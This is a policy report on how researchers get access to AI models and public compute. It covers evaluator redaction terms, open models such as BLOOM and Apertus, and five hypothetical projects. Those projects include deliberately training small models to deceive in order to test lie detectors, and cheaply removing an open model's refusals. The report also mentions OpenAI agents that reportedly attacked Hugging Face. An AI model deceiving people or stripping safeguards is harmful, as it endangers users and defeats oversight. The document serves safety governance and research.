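*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. However, when METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster.

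Readers know this because METR had negotiated the right to disclose when redactions affected its findings. The right is valuable because a heavily edited report could otherwise pass for a complete one. But readers learn only that evidence is missing, so they have to trust METR's judgment about what it showed.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to internal models to study the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the exceptions noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Two reports on different subjects are too few to establish a pattern, but evaluators who see more may plausibly be able to publish a smaller share of it.

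OpenAI's pilots have similar rules and some extra ones. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version. Apollo Research, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

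Reports may also come out late. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A fixed delay makes sense for a working attack, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company's safety tests are poor, because publishing that finding helps attackers less directly.

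These terms improve on OpenAI's earlier contracts. Excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) show that those contracts required outside testers to submit their work for written approval before publishing it, and treated results from unreleased models as confidential. Under the new arrangement, Transluce has editorial control over everything that is not redacted.

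### Why ordinary academics are still outside

The companies choose whom to admit, and have admitted a few specialist organizations. Each visitor needs a desk, a secure computer, a background check and company employees with time to answer questions. The companies can provide this for six people from METR, but not for the roughly 900 teams that have used NAIRR.

The working conditions also suit professional evaluators better than academics. A lecturer cannot easily spend four months in a company's office during term. If the company redacts a doctoral student's best evidence, the student may have no thesis, and even without redactions other researchers could not repeat the work. METR can accept these limits because its job is to judge one company at one time, whereas academics usually want a result that others can check and build on.

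The other reason is commercial caution. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. Those secrets would be hard to keep in a university department with dozens of visitors and students who later take jobs at rival companies.

The forum post *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap between insiders and outsiders may widen, which matters partly because employees can study their company's newest models and also use them as tools for safety research. Outsiders who have to wait for the public version would therefore work more slowly, even on subjects unrelated to that company.

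### Could a public program broker access?

Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended that policy makers create an independently mediated program for structured access. A public body would decide which researchers qualify and settle disputes between them and the companies. The US and UK governments could build on existing work, since NAIRR already distributes companies' credits and the UK AI Security Institute already tests their models.

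The National Deep Inference Fabric suggests how such a program could work. A researcher at a state university might find a signal inside an open model that predicts when the model is about to lie, and want to know whether a closed model has it too. The broker would first check her training and her project, much as a secure data centre does under the Five Safes. She would write and debug her code on the fabric, where mistakes do little harm. The broker would then send the finished code to the company, which would run it on its own servers and return a table of how accurately each layer predicts a lie.

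The broker's staff would check the table for dangerous material before the researcher received it. The company would have perhaps two weeks to identify trade secrets, but the broker would decide what to remove. The researcher would not need to receive the model's weights or work in the company's office. A second team could later check the result by sending the same code, as long as the company had kept that version of the model.

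Funding would be easier to arrange than cooperation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic itself is paying Accenture, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding. A broker could fund the research with contributions from every company without letting any one company choose the researchers.

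But a broker can't provide access if the companies refuse. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). A program for academics can't count on access if even a specialist government institute can't. The White House Accord that Anthropic signed in September commits companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the companies can choose those firms themselves.

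The EU has more leverage because signatories to the Code are already expected to accept evaluators after a model's release. Companies could let a public broker handle the applications, which would save them work and answer the complaint that they choose their own examiners. Elsewhere, a government could ask for research access when it buys a company's models for its own use. Making access a condition of joining NAIRR would be riskier, since companies that only donate could leave.

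A broker should start with models that companies have already withdrawn from sale. Trade secrets in these models are worth less, and the models are less likely to be more capable than open ones. Findings about an old model may not apply to the newest one, but researchers could at least learn whether results from open models carry over to closed ones. For current models, the program could begin by giving researchers word probabilities and a version guaranteed not to change. It could add internal measurements once the output checks had worked for about a year.

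## Open models trained on public supercomputers

Publicly funded teams have trained some large open models on public supercomputers. Safety researchers can study these models freely, but other people can misuse them. Two such models, BLOOM and Apertus, are a practical test of whether free compute creates proliferation risk.

### BLOOM

Hundreds of researchers in a collaboration called BigScience built BLOOM, a language model that covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. They trained it on Jean Zay, a French government supercomputer, with a grant of computing time from the national agency GENCI. The largest version has 176 billion parameters. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that training it on 366 billion tokens took three and a half months on 384 A100s, or about 1.08 million GPU-hours. The parameter formula gives 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about 32% of what the chips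 could have done in that time at peak speed.

The final run produced only about 37% of the carbon emissions from BigScience's computing. Trial runs, evaluation and other processes produced the rest. If GPU-hours were split in the same proportion, the whole project used nearly 3 million of them.

BigScience released BLOOM's weights in 2022 under a Responsible AI License. The license is free and forbids 13 uses, including exploiting children and giving medical advice. It also covers models that people make by retraining BLOOM or by teaching a smaller model to imitate it. BigScience based these restrictions on its ethical charter and its description of the model's limits. Le Scao and colleagues mention no restrictions from GENCI.

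### Apertus

Apertus came three years later and took about 17 times as much computing. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, whose Alps machine has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,800 languages. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Apertus* that this took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 6 million GPU-hours, again at about 32% of the chips' peak speed. Including failures and downtime, which the 6 million leaves out, they expect a repeat to take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours.

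The host centre's engineers tuned the software, set aside part of the machine for large jobs and extended the usual time limits to 48 hours. Hernández-Cano and colleagues do not mention any condition set by the centre on who could use the finished model. The model's permissive license allows commercial use and, unlike BLOOM's, does not list forbidden purposes.

The Apertus team assumed that people would use retraining to remove any safeguards added after the main training. It therefore filtered toxic text and personal information out of the training data before training began. It did not try to make the model resist jailbreaks, leaving that to whoever builds a product on it. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the 70-billion-parameter version responded harmfully in 32% of cases, compared with 39% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 8% for EuroLLM-22B, another publicly supported European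 model. The team also tested Apertus by hand on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons and found nothing that justified delaying the release.

### Why a license binds only those who obey it

A company can enforce its usage policy by closing accounts, but BigScience cannot cut off someone who has downloaded BLOOM. To enforce the license, it would have to learn of the breach, identify the person and sue, perhaps in another country. By then the harm would already have happened, and no court could find and delete every copy. Someone planning a serious crime already risks prison, so the threat of a lawsuit over a software license adds almost no deterrence.

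BLOOM's license can prevent some careless uses by respectable organizations. A hospital's lawyers would probably stop it from using BLOOM to interpret test results, and a company might choose another model rather than argue over what the restrictions mean. The license does very little to reduce proliferation risk, and Apertus lost little protection against deliberate misuse by being released without similar restrictions.

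There seems to be no well-documented case of serious misuse of either model. This is weak evidence of safety, because nobody can monitor copies on private machines and a fraudster has no reason to reveal which model wrote an email. BLOOM's record is more informative because its release gave the public something new. Few models of its size were open to everyone in 2022, whereas many strong open models were already available when Apertus was released. But BLOOM could not do much by current standards, so its record is a poor guide to the effects of releasing a more capable model.

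### EuroHPC's rules

Neither model depended on the European Union's own supercomputing program, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys machines jointly with member states and shares computing time on them. EuroHPC is now the main route to large public machines for many European researchers. Its founding law is *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), which the Council of the European Union has since amended.

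Users must be based in the EU or in a country associated with certain EU programs. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories* lists the UK and Switzerland among the eligible countries for the older machines, so a UK charity could apply for some of them but a US nonprofit could not. Access is free. The AI Factories, which are support centers built around EuroHPC's AI machines, reserve their industrial call for companies. Awards on that call's Fast Lane route go up to 50,000 GPU-hours, according to EXCELLERAT's *Open Calls and Funding*, and larger awards go through a Large Scale route. Universities and research institutes use a separate science call, whose awards last six months.

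An earlier call for AI projects from EuroHPC JU (2024) required the lead researcher to have an employment contract lasting at least three months beyond the end of the award. Awards lasted a year, so a postdoctoral researcher with twelve months left on a contract could not lead a project. The call also excluded independent researchers, as ACCESS and NAIRR do.

Under the founding law, use of the machines should "focus on civilian applications". The text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)569* also lets the EU claim direct access for emergencies and for its own security and defense, which could be useful if a new model had to be tested urgently. The 2024 call went further and made applicants promise not to use their results for military purposes. ENCCS (2021), Sweden's supercomputing support center, explained that paying companies would skip peer review but could run only civilian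 applications, and that people and countries under EU embargo were excluded.

The military promise has the same weakness as BLOOM's license. The law expects most users to share their results openly, so a team could keep its promise and still publish a model that an army could download. The duty to share is at least more flexible than NAIRR's, because it follows the EU's general research rules, under which data should be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". A team could cite that principle if it withheld hazardous weights.

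Ethics review is the least developed part of the selection process. In the 2024 call, staff checked the paperwork, the host site checked that the project would run, and two outside experts scored it on excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. The published steps include no ethics review, though the call's separate terms of reference may raise the subject. The current science call, EuroHPC JU's *AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects*, has a stated focus on ethical AI but uses the same three criteria. A reviewer could object to a dangerous project under "impact", but the criteria don't require reviewers to look for danger. Access is due within a month of each deadline, and a short question about hazardous data or outputs would hardly delay it.

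### The largest UK award against the legal thresholds

The largest award in UKRI's 2026 open access call was 1.4 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI's GH200 chips peak at about 989 trillion operations per second, so at 40% utilisation the award yields:

1,400,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is enough to train a model with 22 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, but the estimate is optimistic. At the 32% utilization that BLOOM and Apertus reached, the award yields 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a team that divided its time as BigScience did would have about a third of that for its final run.

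Regulators use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Commission's guidelines treat a language model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP as general-purpose, which brings duties such as documentation. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, EU law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer must test and secure it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies above 10²⁶ FLOP. The table converts each figure into GH200 time at 40% utilisation and prices it at $5 per GPU-hour, the rate used earlier.

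| Model, award or threshold | FLOP | GPU-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose threshold | 10²³ | 70,000 | $350,000 |
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10²³ | 270,000 | $1.4 million |
| Largest 2026 UK award | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 million | $7 million |
| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 million | $24 million |
| EU systemic-risk threshold | 10²⁵ | 7 million | $35 million |
| California threshold | 10²⁶ | 70 million | $350 million |

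The award is about twenty times the lowest EU threshold, a fifth of the higher one and a fiftieth of California's. Renting the same time would cost $3.5 million at half the assumed rate. A real project would probably cost more than the table suggests, since it would also have to pay for staff, storage and failed runs. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts the cost of a run of only 10²⁴ FLOP in the high millions of dollars.

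No single project in the UK call could approach 10²⁵ FLOP. The call's entire budget of 8 million GPU-hours would only just exceed it, and Isambard-AI would need about 54 days to reach it with every GPU training one model. Larger public machines will change this. A draft law from November 2025, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), describes the best AI Factories as suited mainly to "middle-range" models and provides for "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 advanced chips. Even at the GH200's speed, 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in three days and 10²⁶ in a month. Those allocating gigafactory time will therefore need to know which projects could cross a threshold.

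### What the thresholds miss

Like a cap on GPU-hours, a threshold on training compute misses people who adapt an existing model. After BLOOM's main training, for example, BigScience trained it further on examples of many tasks to make it better at following instructions. This used 13 billion tokens, about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, or under 4% of the original training. On GH200s it would take about 9,600 GPU-hours, which fits within a single Gateway award. Performance levelled off after 1 to 6 billion tokens, so most of the benefit took even less compute.

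Removing safeguards can take even less compute. The late training stage for Tülu 405B described earlier needed about 350 GPU-hours, which would cost $1,750 to rent. The Commission's guidelines cover modified models, but as a rule of thumb they give the modifier a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original compute. For a model that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, that threshold is more than six times the largest UK award. Modifying such a model for a harmful purpose could take less than a thousandth of the threshold.

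The rule makes sense for regulators, who don't want to burden every small company that adapts an open model, but it is a poor guide for a compute provider. If Isambard-AI's staff examined only projects above 10²³ FLOP, they would scrutinize a harmless weather model and ignore a week-long job that made a chatbot answer questions about nerve agents.

Training thresholds also don't cover how people use a finished model. Spread over a year, 1.4 million GPU-hours equals 160 GPUs running continuously, enough to run about fourteen copies of Llama 3.1 405B. Someone could use them to generate propaganda or search for software flaws without training anything. Training methods also keep improving, so a fixed number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year.

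### Biological models

A compute threshold is least useful for models trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences. Scientists use these models to design medicines or predict how a mutation will change a virus. A model that predicts whether a mutation will make a virus spread more easily could help a vaccine team prepare for it, but could also help someone choose a more dangerous strain.

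Biological models are mostly small. Epoch AI surveyed 1,196 of them, including some general language models that are good at biology. Nearly all were released since September 2024. Where developers reported training compute, it ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP, so the largest UK award would be enough to train any of them. Epoch AI concluded that progress depends more on the amount and quality of data than on compute. If so, capping GPU-hours would slow legitimate biologists without restricting the data that a misuser needs most.

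Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguard, and most of those were leading commercial language models. Among all other models, the figure was 1.4%, or about 17 models. About six of these were trained on data that excluded hazardous sequences. They include Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter genome model from the Arc Institute, and the open version of the protein model ESM3, both trained without sequences from certain viruses. For most of the rest, the safeguard was safety training after the main training run.

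These figures may be somewhat low. Language models extracted most of the information from papers, and people checked every entry that reported a safeguard but only a small share of those that did not. Developers may also have taken precautions without reporting them. Neither possibility is likely to raise the share from 1.4% to anything large. Many of the models without reported safeguards may not need any, since a tool for designing small drug molecules is very different from one for predicting how a virus infects people.

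Universities built most of the models in the survey and are the main users of public compute. Conditions on compute allocations could therefore cover developers that commercial rules and the highest thresholds do not cover.

There is little evidence on how well leaving data out of training works. Epoch AI did not test it, and warned that if the weights are public, someone can restore the missing ability by retraining the model on the excluded material. Retraining a model of Evo 2's size on 1 billion letters of DNA would take about 170 GPU-hours, or $850 of rented time, according to the usual formula, which is only approximate for this kind of model. Whoever did this would also have to find suitable data and judge whether the retrained model was any good, which is probably harder than finding the money.

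NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that general biological models still do badly at predicting the effects of viral mutations and at cases unlike their training data. A filtered model's poor score on viruses therefore would not prove that the filter worked. A fair test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the viral sequences and one without, then retrain both on the same small set of viruses and compare them. The amount of retraining the filtered model needed to catch up would show how much protection the filter gave. The test would suit a public compute allocation well, provided that the unfiltered model stayed on the host's servers.

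The weakness NTI describes is some reassurance about present risk, but it may not last, and weights published now will still be available when someone finds a better way to adapt them. Leaving out data that a project does not need is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and raises the skill that misuse requires. But developers of vaccines and antivirals often need the sequences that a filter removes. For them, controlling who can run the finished model makes more sense than banning the data, much as OpenAI vets organizations before giving them fuller answers on biology.

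### What free compute adds

Small awards of public compute add little proliferation risk, because they let a misuser do almost nothing that they could not do otherwise. Someone who wanted to remove an open model's safeguards could save $1,750 in rent by applying for a Gateway award, but they would have to involve a UK organization, describe a project to officials, wait up to two months and leave records on a university's computer. Renting is quicker and more private. Running the finished model is also cheap, since Apertus 70B fits on two 80-gigabyte H100s, which cost $10 an hour at the same rate.

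The largest awards are more valuable to a misuser, because few criminals have $7 million to spend on GPUs. But using one to train a general language model from scratch would make little sense, because a team with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would struggle to match models that are already free. Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, took about twenty times that much compute. The blog post *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January, though on a generous definition of catching up.

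A dishonest team could get more from a large award by running existing models for a cyberattack or a propaganda campaign. The host can guard against this better than any license can, because the work runs on its own machine. The host can limit Internet connections, ask why a training project has stopped training, and end the job.

The more likely danger is that honest researchers might follow every rule and still publish a model that does something harmful better than anything else people can download. Apertus raised a mild version of this problem. Its developers recognized that a model fluent in neglected languages could help someone spread propaganda in them, and they tested for this before release. The benefit to ordinary speakers of those languages probably outweighs the risk, and no filter could remove the risk without also removing the benefit. Deciding whether to release a strong biology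 model could be much harder.

Vetting applicants does not help when the applicants mean well, so programs also need a check before the weights leave the supercomputer. The team could run its model and the best existing open model on the same tests of dangerous capability. It should lightly retrain both models first, since an outsider could do the same. If the new model scores no higher, publication adds little risk, and the program should not delay it. If it scores clearly higher, specialists should decide whether to publish the weights, keep them on the host's servers or release only the findings. The check would take a few hundred GPU-hours, far less than 1% of the largest award.

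Most general language models would pass easily, and safety researchers have good reason to want them published. BigScience released BLOOM in six sizes, so researchers can check whether a fault grows with model size. The Apertus team published its training code, the scripts for rebuilding its data and copies of the model saved during training. It also planted known texts in the training data to measure how much the model memorized, and released material for studying deliberate data poisoning.

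## Five research projects under different terms

California is still working out the terms for CalCompute, a public computing cluster it may build for researchers, so its planners can learn from the mistakes of the programs described so far, which already have terms.

### CalCompute's unwritten rules

CalCompute comes from SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. The law's text, as reproduced on the legal website Counsel Stack, calls for a consortium of 14 academics, technical experts, labor representatives and public-interest advocates. The consortium must design the cluster, preferably housed within the University of California, and send the legislature a report by January 1, 2027. The report must recommend how to choose users and projects.

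Under the law, the design should promote AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". But the law makes only two purposes compulsory, research that benefits the public and wider access to computing, and neither guarantees safety researchers a share.

This part of the law takes effect only when the legislature provides money for it, and the state left CalCompute out of its budget in May. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that an independent group then formed its own consortium, with the approval of the state's Government Operations Agency. The group includes researchers from seven California universities and expects to finish its report on time. However, the law has state officials and legislative leaders appoint the consortium's members, so if the legislature funds the cluster later, an official consortium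 could start again.

The nonprofit behind the effort, also called CalCompute, is working with very little money. Its funding request was for $3,700 for language models to help with the writing and $10,000 for computing. Its plan lists several open questions, including who may use the cluster, for what, with which safeguards, and how to stop people from using open models on it to harm the public. CalCompute's planners have made a good start by raising that last question, which is not among the criteria that ACCESS and NAIRR reviewers use.

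The Government Operations Agency published its own AI safety recommendations on November 16. According to StateScoop, it wants CalCompute to give independent researchers the computing power to test advanced AI systems. The money would come from a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay independent verification organizations to check their safety. The surcharge would make CalCompute less dependent on company donations than NAIRR is, but it might not raise much. If developers paid $50 million a year in fees, a 5% surcharge would raise $2.5 million, enough for 500,000 GPU-hours at $5 each. The money may also come late, because SB 813, a California bill that The Next Web (2026) describes, would give the agency until January 1, 2028 to certify the verification organizations.

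Researchers cannot test closed models with computing power alone, because those models stay on their developers' servers. The five invented applications below need different things from a program, and for some of them computing time is the easiest to get.

### Interpretability on an open model

A doctoral student wants to know whether a language model keeps an internal record that an answer it has just given is false. She plans to study an open model with 70 billion parameters.

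Like Apertus 70B, the model fits on two H100s, but she would like four, to leave room for the internal activity she records. Running four GPUs continuously for 90 days uses about 8,600 GPU-hours, which is within the UK's Gateway limit. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* also includes algorithms that give clear explanations for their decisions among its sample topics. UKRI now awards Gateway time every two weeks and expects successful applicants to have access about a month after applying. The project's leader needs an employment contract that outlasts the project, so her supervisor might have to apply for her.

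In the United States, she could apply to ACCESS or NAIRR, or use the National Deep Inference Fabric if it hosts the model she wants. Her main risk is graduating without a new employer, because she would then lose her eligibility for ACCESS and NAIRR, even if the study was half finished.

Lenient terms would do little harm here. Her paper might help someone switch off the model's refusals, but people can already do that cheaply without it.

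### A refusal benchmark for closed models

A small nonprofit wants to compare how reliably five companies' models refuse harmful requests. It has written 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones that look similar, such as a question about storing pesticides safely. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The nonprofit will send each request ten times to each model. At about 1,000 tokens per exchange and $10 per million tokens, this costs $100 per model, or $500 in total.

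OpenAI's $1,000 credit award would cover OpenAI's share of the testing costs ten times over, and its *Researcher Access Program application* invites proposals on red-teaming. NAIRR might also accept the project under security and trust. But half of the nonprofit's prompts are harmful by design, and neither program exempts it from the usage policy. Anthropic acts when an organization's rate of violations reaches a threshold, so the nonprofit might lose its account there on the first afternoon. Klyman and colleagues described how this leaves researchers to either wait for access programs that may not respond or risk losing their accounts.

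If any of the five companies closes the account, the comparison is incomplete. The company with the strictest enforcement might also have the safest model, so leaving it out would bias the results.

An exemption from the companies' usage policies would limit the risk from impostors as much as a technical safe harbor would. If the nonprofit published every request, a company could train its next model to refuse those exact requests without making it safer in general. The nonprofit should therefore publish its method, its scores and a sample of requests, and keep the rest for future tests. A program that required it to publish them all would make the benchmark less useful.

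### A small model trained to deceive

Several research groups have built detectors meant to reveal when a model is lying. A fair test of them requires models that lie on purpose and honest models for comparison. A university team proposes to make ten of each by retraining an open model with 8 billion parameters on 50 million tokens of examples. Training each one takes 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or less than two GPU-hours. Renting the GPUs for all twenty would cost about $170, and applying for public compute might take longer than the training.

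A Gateway award, an Explore project at ACCESS or a NAIRR start-up request would be more than enough. The proposal might still alarm a reviewer unfamiliar with AI safety, since "we will train a model to deceive people" sounds like a reason to refuse, so the proposal's first sentence should explain the purpose. The team should also be careful about where it gets its examples of deception. OpenAI's 2024 early-access terms, for instance, banned using a model's answers to train another model.

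Open publication complicates the test, which works only if the people running the detectors don't know which models lie. NAIRR posts each project's abstract after making an award, so the abstract should not identify the lying models. The team could release all twenty models identified only by number, collect the detectors' results, and, a few months later, publish which ones lie. Each model should carry a warning that it may deceive its users, so nobody builds a product on it by mistake.

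A small chatbot that lies adds little danger, because anyone can tell an ordinary open model to lie. An agent that hides its actions while using a computer is riskier. If the team wants to train one, the host should cut off the agent's Internet access and keep it away from other users' files.

### A biology test without refusals

A biosecurity group wants to measure how much a model could help a beginner make a virus more dangerous. It plans to test one leading closed model and one strong open model, using versions that don't refuse requests.

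No program in this comparison would give the group the access it needs to the closed model. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is only for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and it still blocks the weapons-related answers the group wants to measure. Anthropic's science credits cover only its standard models. A government institute or an embedded evaluator might get a helpful-only version, but an ordinary research group would probably have to join one of them.

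By contrast, the group could remove the open model's refusals on a public supercomputer with a few hundred GPU-hours. The published review criteria at ACCESS, NAIRR and Gateway would not require anyone to ask whether this was safe. An alert reviewer might still object, but if nobody did, NAIRR's publication rule could push the group to release its results, including correct answers that a beginner could follow.

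So the company programs are too strict for this project and the public ones are too loose. Good terms would let the group publish its scores and keep the model's answers on the host's servers, where other approved experts could check the scoring.

### A 7-billion-parameter model on filtered data

The last applicant, a lecturer at a British university, wants to train a language model without text about dangerous biology and test how hard it is to teach the model the missing knowledge later. Her model has 7 billion parameters, and she plans to train it on 500 billion tokens:

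6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 5 × 10¹¹ = 2.1 × 10²² FLOP

At 40% utilization, one of Isambard-AI's GH200 chips performs about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so the run needs about 14,750 GPU-hours. A Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours would run out about two-thirds of the way through. The 2026 open access call had a minimum of 50,000, more than three times what she needs, and closed in July.

Rapid Access offers 20,000 GPU-hours, but UKRI restricts it to UK-registered businesses developing products, so a university team can't apply. UKRI also lets a Gateway project that has used over 90% of its award request a single top-up of another 50%, if enough of the three months remains. That would bring her total to 15,000 GPU-hours, about 250 more than she needs.

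This plan would work only if she started training before knowing whether UKRI would approve the top-up, averaged at least 39.3% utilization, and had no failed runs. At the 32% utilization that the BLOOM and Apertus teams achieved, training would need about 18,400 GPU-hours, and her allocation would run out when it was 81% complete. A safer choice is to plan for 330 billion tokens, which fits the original award at 40% utilization.

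She also needs an unfiltered model for comparison, and the two runs together take about 29,500 GPU-hours. UKRI does not limit the number of Gateway applications from one researcher, but each must stand alone, and a filtered model would show little without the comparison. If she trained three of each to rule out chance, she would need about 88,500 GPU-hours, a large enough request for the open access call. But UKRI scored those proposals partly on their fit with its science priorities and on applicants' previous use of GPUs, so a newcomer studying AI safety would have been at a disadvantage.

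The same lecturer in Ohio would have a much easier time. NAIRR sets no fixed upper limit, accepts projects of up to a year, and has cited an application for about 100,000 GPU-hours as a model. She would need to time a short training run first and explain why her study belongs under security or trust.

The finished models would probably be weaker than many that people can already download, so publishing them adds little risk. The text that the filter removed could be more dangerous, because it is a ready-made collection of the most hazardous documents in the training data. A program that requires researchers to share their data should let her publish a description of the filter and keep the removed text private.

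### Three levels of terms

Published proposals for graded access mostly classify people or models. Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators deeper access when more depends on the result, and *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes checking who is asking and why. RUSI's matrix matches types of access to the risks they create. The five applications suggest that a public program should first consider what a project is likely to produce, since a researcher who proposes a harmless study could later propose a dangerous one.

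Two questions on the application form would sort most projects. The first is whether the work would break a rule for ordinary users, such as a ban on asking for dangerous instructions. The second is whether it could produce anything that would give someone more help in causing serious harm than they can already get. If both answers are no, the project gets light rules. A yes to the first calls for a written exemption, and a yes to the second calls for strict controls.

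| | Ordinary work | Red-teaming | Hazardous work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | The interpretability study, the deceptive chatbots and the filtered model | The refusal benchmark | The biology test |
| Before it starts | Usual technical review | Registered plan and written exemption | Training, identity checks and specialist review |
| Where it runs | Any suitable machine | Public machine or company service | Secure servers, with no unchecked downloads |
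| What the team publishes | Nearly everything | Scores at once, working attacks after a fixed delay | Scores after a check, with hazardous material kept on the servers |

The exemption could be a one-page document that names the researchers, the models, the kinds of request, the maximum number of prompts and an end date. Within those limits, the usage policy and any content ban on the public machine would not apply, and the account would stay open while an independent reviewer looked into complaints. Longpre and colleagues proposed most of these protections in 2024.

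The company has to agree too, because a public program cannot waive a private company's rules. NAIRR would have to renegotiate with its donors, who could leave. CalCompute has no established company partners to lose, so it could include the exemption in its first contracts. Because its report must describe any proposed agreements with companies in detail, it could also let the public see the wording before anyone signs.

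For hazardous work, a program could grant access in stages. Under UKRI's *AIRR Innovator route*, a team that had not already used a Gateway award got a month's trial and received the full allocation only after proving that its plan would work. The biosecurity group could likewise spend its first month on harmless biology questions, using the same software and storage as in the real test. Staff would allow the real test only after checking that no answers leave the server.

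Some applicants would answer the two questions dishonestly. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires organizations to guarantee that their application forms are accurate. A public program could do the same, making a false answer a breach of contract. This would give the program clear grounds to remove a careless team, though it would not deter a determined criminal, who would rent GPUs instead.

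### Cost and delay

Strict reviews are expensive, but few projects would need them. If a program supported 800 projects and 2% were hazardous, it would have 16 to review. At $10,000 each, the reviews would cost $160,000, or about 2% of the yearly budget of NAIRR's new operations center. Secure servers and the staff to run them would cost more, so several programs should share one facility.

Testing can cost far more than the reviews. METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used about $400,000 in API credits, according to The Next Web, or 400 times the largest award from OpenAI's researcher program. OpenAI provided the credits free. METR had planned to spend two days on the investigation but took six, and used an AI model to read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. A public program could not pay for many such studies, whatever its terms.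 But the refusal benchmark needs only $500 and permission, so the cost of the largest investigations is no reason to refuse smaller ones an exemption.

Delay is a better objection, since a model may change before anyone approves the test. For red-teamers, the exemption could take effect after ten working days unless the program or the company gives a written reason against it. Hazardous projects shouldn't start by default, but programs could train and check evaluators before a new model appears, so that only the project needs approval when it does. Even then, the strict level would probably be too slow for a model due out the following week, and government institutes would have to do the first tests.

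### Gatekeepers and established institutions

Whoever grants the exemptions could deny them to critics. Longpre and colleagues warned that AI companies might favor researchers who share their values. They compared the companies with social media platforms, which can avoid damaging headlines and lawsuits by limiting what researchers see. Having a public body decide would reduce this danger but not remove it. In June, for example, California negotiated a half-price deal with Anthropic for state agencies to use Claude. If CalCompute reviewed a proposal to test Claude, the officials who manage that contract should have no part in the decision.

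Programs can also limit their discretion. They could give written reasons for each refusal, allow an appeal to someone outside the program, and publish yearly totals of approvals and refusals at each level. When too many good projects compete for the same machine, programs could choose among them by lottery, as UKRI does, which leaves less room for favoritism. The lottery should include only projects that have passed the safety checks.

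Graded terms could also favor universities and large laboratories, which already have security officers and lawyers. For example, OpenAI's special access program for biology excludes small groups without a service agreement, however skilled their members are. Light rules for ordinary work would help small groups most, because few of their projects would need a security officer. UKRI gives first-time users priority among the best Gateway applications, and other programs could easily copy that.

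The strict level would remain harder for small groups, partly because two people working from home cannot properly guard a dangerous model. A host could guard it for them by providing secure servers and training the researchers. CalCompute's planners already recognize that researchers outside the University of California are at a disadvantage. If the university runs the cluster, its campuses could sponsor independent researchers who pass the checks, giving them the email address and institutional backing that ACCESS and NAIRR require.
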